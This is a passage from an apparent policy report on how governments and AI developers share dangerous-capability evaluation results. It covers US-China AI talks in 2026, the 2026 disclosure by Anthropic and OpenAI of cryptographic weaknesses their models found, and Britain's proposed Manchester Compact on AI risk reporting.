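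The difference in wording makes sense because the reports have different readers. California's reports are public, so attackers can read them, and the company can withhold what it judges too dangerous to include. The European report goes to a regulator, and the company can withhold material on national security grounds only if a law requires it to.

These clauses save a company from having to choose which law to break. But the material that the ITAR or the Atomic Energy Act forces it to remove is likely to concern the model's most dangerous capabilities, so the AI Office would see a risk rating without the evidence behind it. The Office could ask the company to apply for a licence, or rely on the assurance of an American agency that has seen the full text.

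SB 53 also deals with the freedom of information problem that hampered the H5N1 plan in 2012. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those reports from the state's public records act.

### Which safety work rivals could share

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes helped each other with dangerous technology. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the Americans gave the Soviets the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

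To see which AI safety research has the same quality, Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation would:

- advance AI capabilities everywhere
- help a rival catch up
- expose secrets about other strategic technology
- give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in a shared system.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these questions to four areas. Verification and protocols seem comparatively safe. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Shared infrastructure and evaluations are harder to cooperate on safely, but they do not advise rivals to avoid these areas.

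The table shows how their four risks apply to different kinds of evaluation work.

| Risk | Work with little of this risk | Work with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI everywhere | Most testing, which measures a model without improving it | Difficult tests that developers adopt as targets |
| Helping a rival catch up | Making tests of harmless abilities more reliable | Elicitation methods, and scored tests that could guide someone building a dangerous system |
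| Exposing other secrets | Tests for bias or false statements | Tests of hacking ability |
| Opportunity for harm | Writing questions together | Joint exercises that give access to models and test systems |

Bucknall and colleagues judge evaluations as a whole, including tests for bias as well as tests for weapons knowledge. Dangerous capability evaluations have most of the features in the right-hand column, so they should be judged more harshly. Bucknall and colleagues' example of elicitation is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers and later became part of how some models normally work. A tester who sends a rival a better prompt for a hacking test may improve the rival's hacking tools.

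They deliberately leave the size of the benefits to later research. An exchange with moderate risks could still be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe, and a perfectly safe one could be pointless.

Verification may also make evaluations easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues describe verifiable audits, which would let an outsider confirm that a reported result is accurate, and early experiments with test environments that keep the questions private. If these methods matured, a Chinese company could prove that its model had scored below an agreed limit without the company handing over the model or the Americans handing over the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare these restrictions on what each side learns to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets member countries photograph each other's territory from the air only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

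### The case for an exchange with China, and the case against

A person who wants help with a weapon can choose among models from any country. If an American model refuses but a freely downloadable Chinese model provides the help, the American refusal achieves little. Each country therefore benefits when the other's developers have good tests of their safeguards, since neither can keep out a pandemic started with help from a foreign model. An older argument, for confidence-building, is that a government that knows nothing about its rival's systems may assume the worst and rush to develop its own.

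One argument against sharing test results with China is that it has capable models of its own and military institutes that work on computing, so it could use a good elicitation method immediately. China could also accept American files and return very little, or return flattering results that nobody can check. US export law would stop much of the exchange anyway.

The risk of sharing test results depends largely on what the recipient lacks. In biology, many tests measure whether a model could help a person with little training, and a state that employs thousands of trained virologists would learn little from the results. The greater danger is a leak from the Chinese institute receiving them to someone less skilled, and this danger exists with every recipient, including allies. In cybersecurity, the main concern is the state itself, because a well-staffed intelligence service could immediately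 use a method that makes a model better at breaking into networks. A government could therefore, without contradiction, refuse to discuss hacking tests with China but send it a list of biological subjects on which models should refuse to help.

American and Chinese researchers already work together a good deal. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. Most of that work is open research, so export law gives it a protection that a confidential exchange of test files would lack.

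### What Chinese laboratories publish

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published an unusually detailed Chinese report on dangerous capabilities. Its researchers tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, deception, self-replication, and biology and chemistry, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red risk zones. No model reached the red zone in any area, and none reached the yellow zone for hacking. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and said a firm answer would require more detailed study of the threats.

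That is a candid disclosure, but the zones, like the risk categories in American system cards, are hard to compare with other developers' ratings. Exchanging threshold definitions would not require sharing dangerous questions, and it would fit what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols.

Chinese companies had disclosed less by then. Bucknall and colleagues mention voluntary safety commitments that a Chinese government think tank drew up and 17 companies signed in 2024. But company reports on new models generally focused on performance, and outsiders learned little about any weapons-related tests the companies had run.

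Foreign testers can partly make up for this because many leading Chinese models are free to download. Reflection tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without needing their makers' cooperation. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with a closed American model, which they can query only if its owner lets them. So the Americans could learn more about China's released models than the Chinese could learn about American ones, which weakens the American incentive to trade test results. But downloading a model does not reveal what its developer found before release or what the developer's unreleased models can do.

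### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the Chinese statement gives few details.

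Neither text defines "incident". The theft of a model would probably qualify, as would an agent that hacks a foreign hospital. A test showing that a model can design a better pathogen might not, since nothing has happened yet. Bucknall and colleagues had recommended agreeing on this definition and on what each side should report to whom. Without that agreement, an official who receives an alarming evaluation has to guess whether the channel is meant for it.

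The dialogue's next round was due in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported on 11 November that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said it was under way. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not list them.

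Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. That week, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A government can take these positions and still want a hotline, since hotlines are most useful between rivals, but officials who see Chinese models as weapons are unlikely to send China the methods for testing them. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

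### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in software makers' mistakes, so they have always existed.

The two companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government gave the first public notice on 2 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate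 and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. Both may be accurate if the weakness endangers a few valuable targets now and everyone else later, but nobody could tell without the details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and that the companies and officials then coordinated their statements to calm people.

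The US government also briefed Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Like the American agencies, it saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation helped people who had no reason to trust two AI companies' claims, because a second government could now vouch for the finding without repeating it.

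Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the findings but said they do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These newer encryption methods are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to switch to these standards in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. They also supported the government's call for others to switch faster. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and would not say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and strengthened safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography.

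### Whom the order of disclosure protected

Telling the US government first gave it time to start protecting its most sensitive networks before attackers knew there was anything to look for. Withholding the method protects everyone, in any country, who has not yet changed their encryption. That is a large group, because the change means replacing software and sometimes hardware in banks, hospitals, phones and power stations.

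The Microsoft team that found a gap in DNA screening could stay silent until a few companies had closed it. Silence would not work for the cryptographic weaknesses, because millions of organisations have to make the repair themselves and will not hurry without a reason. The companies disclosing the weaknesses therefore had to accept an attention hazard. Attackers now know that such weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them. They can also narrow their search a little using the reassurances that the post-quantum standards are safe and that the findings are unrelated to recent Anthropic papers on another branch of cryptography. The Financial Times narrowed it further by reporting that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance.

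Without more detail, an organisation that cannot replace all its systems at once does not know which to replace first, and independent cryptographers cannot check the claim or look for a cheaper partial defence. The Rupture Brief points out, for example, that the companies did not say whether the finding affects the elliptic-curve mathematics that Bitcoin uses to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. But naming the affected algorithm would help attackers choose a target as much as it would help defenders set priorities.

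The United States is not publicly known to have briefed any government other than Britain's before 2 December. Officials in Paris, Nairobi or Beijing seem to have learned of the problem from the same notices as everyone else. An adversary that has been recording encrypted messages may be able to read them once it finds the weakness, and later changes to the encryption cannot protect messages it already has. Each week before the warning therefore added to the messages it might eventually read. Outsiders cannot work out how many weeks passed because the companies keep their dates secret.

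The NSA, the first recipient, also had mixed interests because it breaks foreign codes and could gain from a weakness that other countries have not repaired. Nothing public suggests that it delayed the warning for this reason, and it urged a rapid change of standards. Still, the companies relied on its advice about when to go public, much as mathematicians did when they sent it their papers for voluntary review in the 1980s. Including an allied agency from the beginning would give other countries more reason to trust the timing.

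Export law may have made it easier for companies to leave the briefing of foreign parties to the government. The Commerce Control List covers systems for defeating encryption and the technology to develop them, so an unpublished method of attack might be controlled technology. A company could have needed a licence to give a foreign bank a full warning.

The secrecy probably won't last long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests a third could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI note that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, withholding the method gives organisations time to change their encryption, and its value depends on how many do so.

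### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Five days before the companies' announcement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had proposed an international agreement that deals with this kind of disclosure. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good ends, such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors.

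The second and fourth guardrails conflict when the risk is a method of attack. In the encryption case, the companies arguably met the second in a weak form, since they told a government quickly and the public eventually heard. But the proposal refers to "governments", in the plural, and does not specify which ones, how soon or in how much detail. Existing rules leave the same gap. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm, loss of control and stolen models, so a mathematical discovery in a company's own tests would probably not count. The models were also unreleased, so the companies probably did not yet have to report on them to anyone.

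Governments can publish a general warning quickly. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that UK AISI's letter about AI systems that help to build their successors had reached him the day before, and that he would release it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The letter assesses a trend and contains no method, so releasing it carried little risk. A compact would need a separate procedure for findings that governments cannot publish. Perhaps every member would receive a short notice naming the kind of system at risk and the remedy, and only agencies that can protect the details would receive them.

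UK AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could help governments without their own testers, provided American companies and officials let the institute pass on what it learns. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. China would then be among the governments entitled to hear about risks, and the United States would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about the next weakness of this kind.
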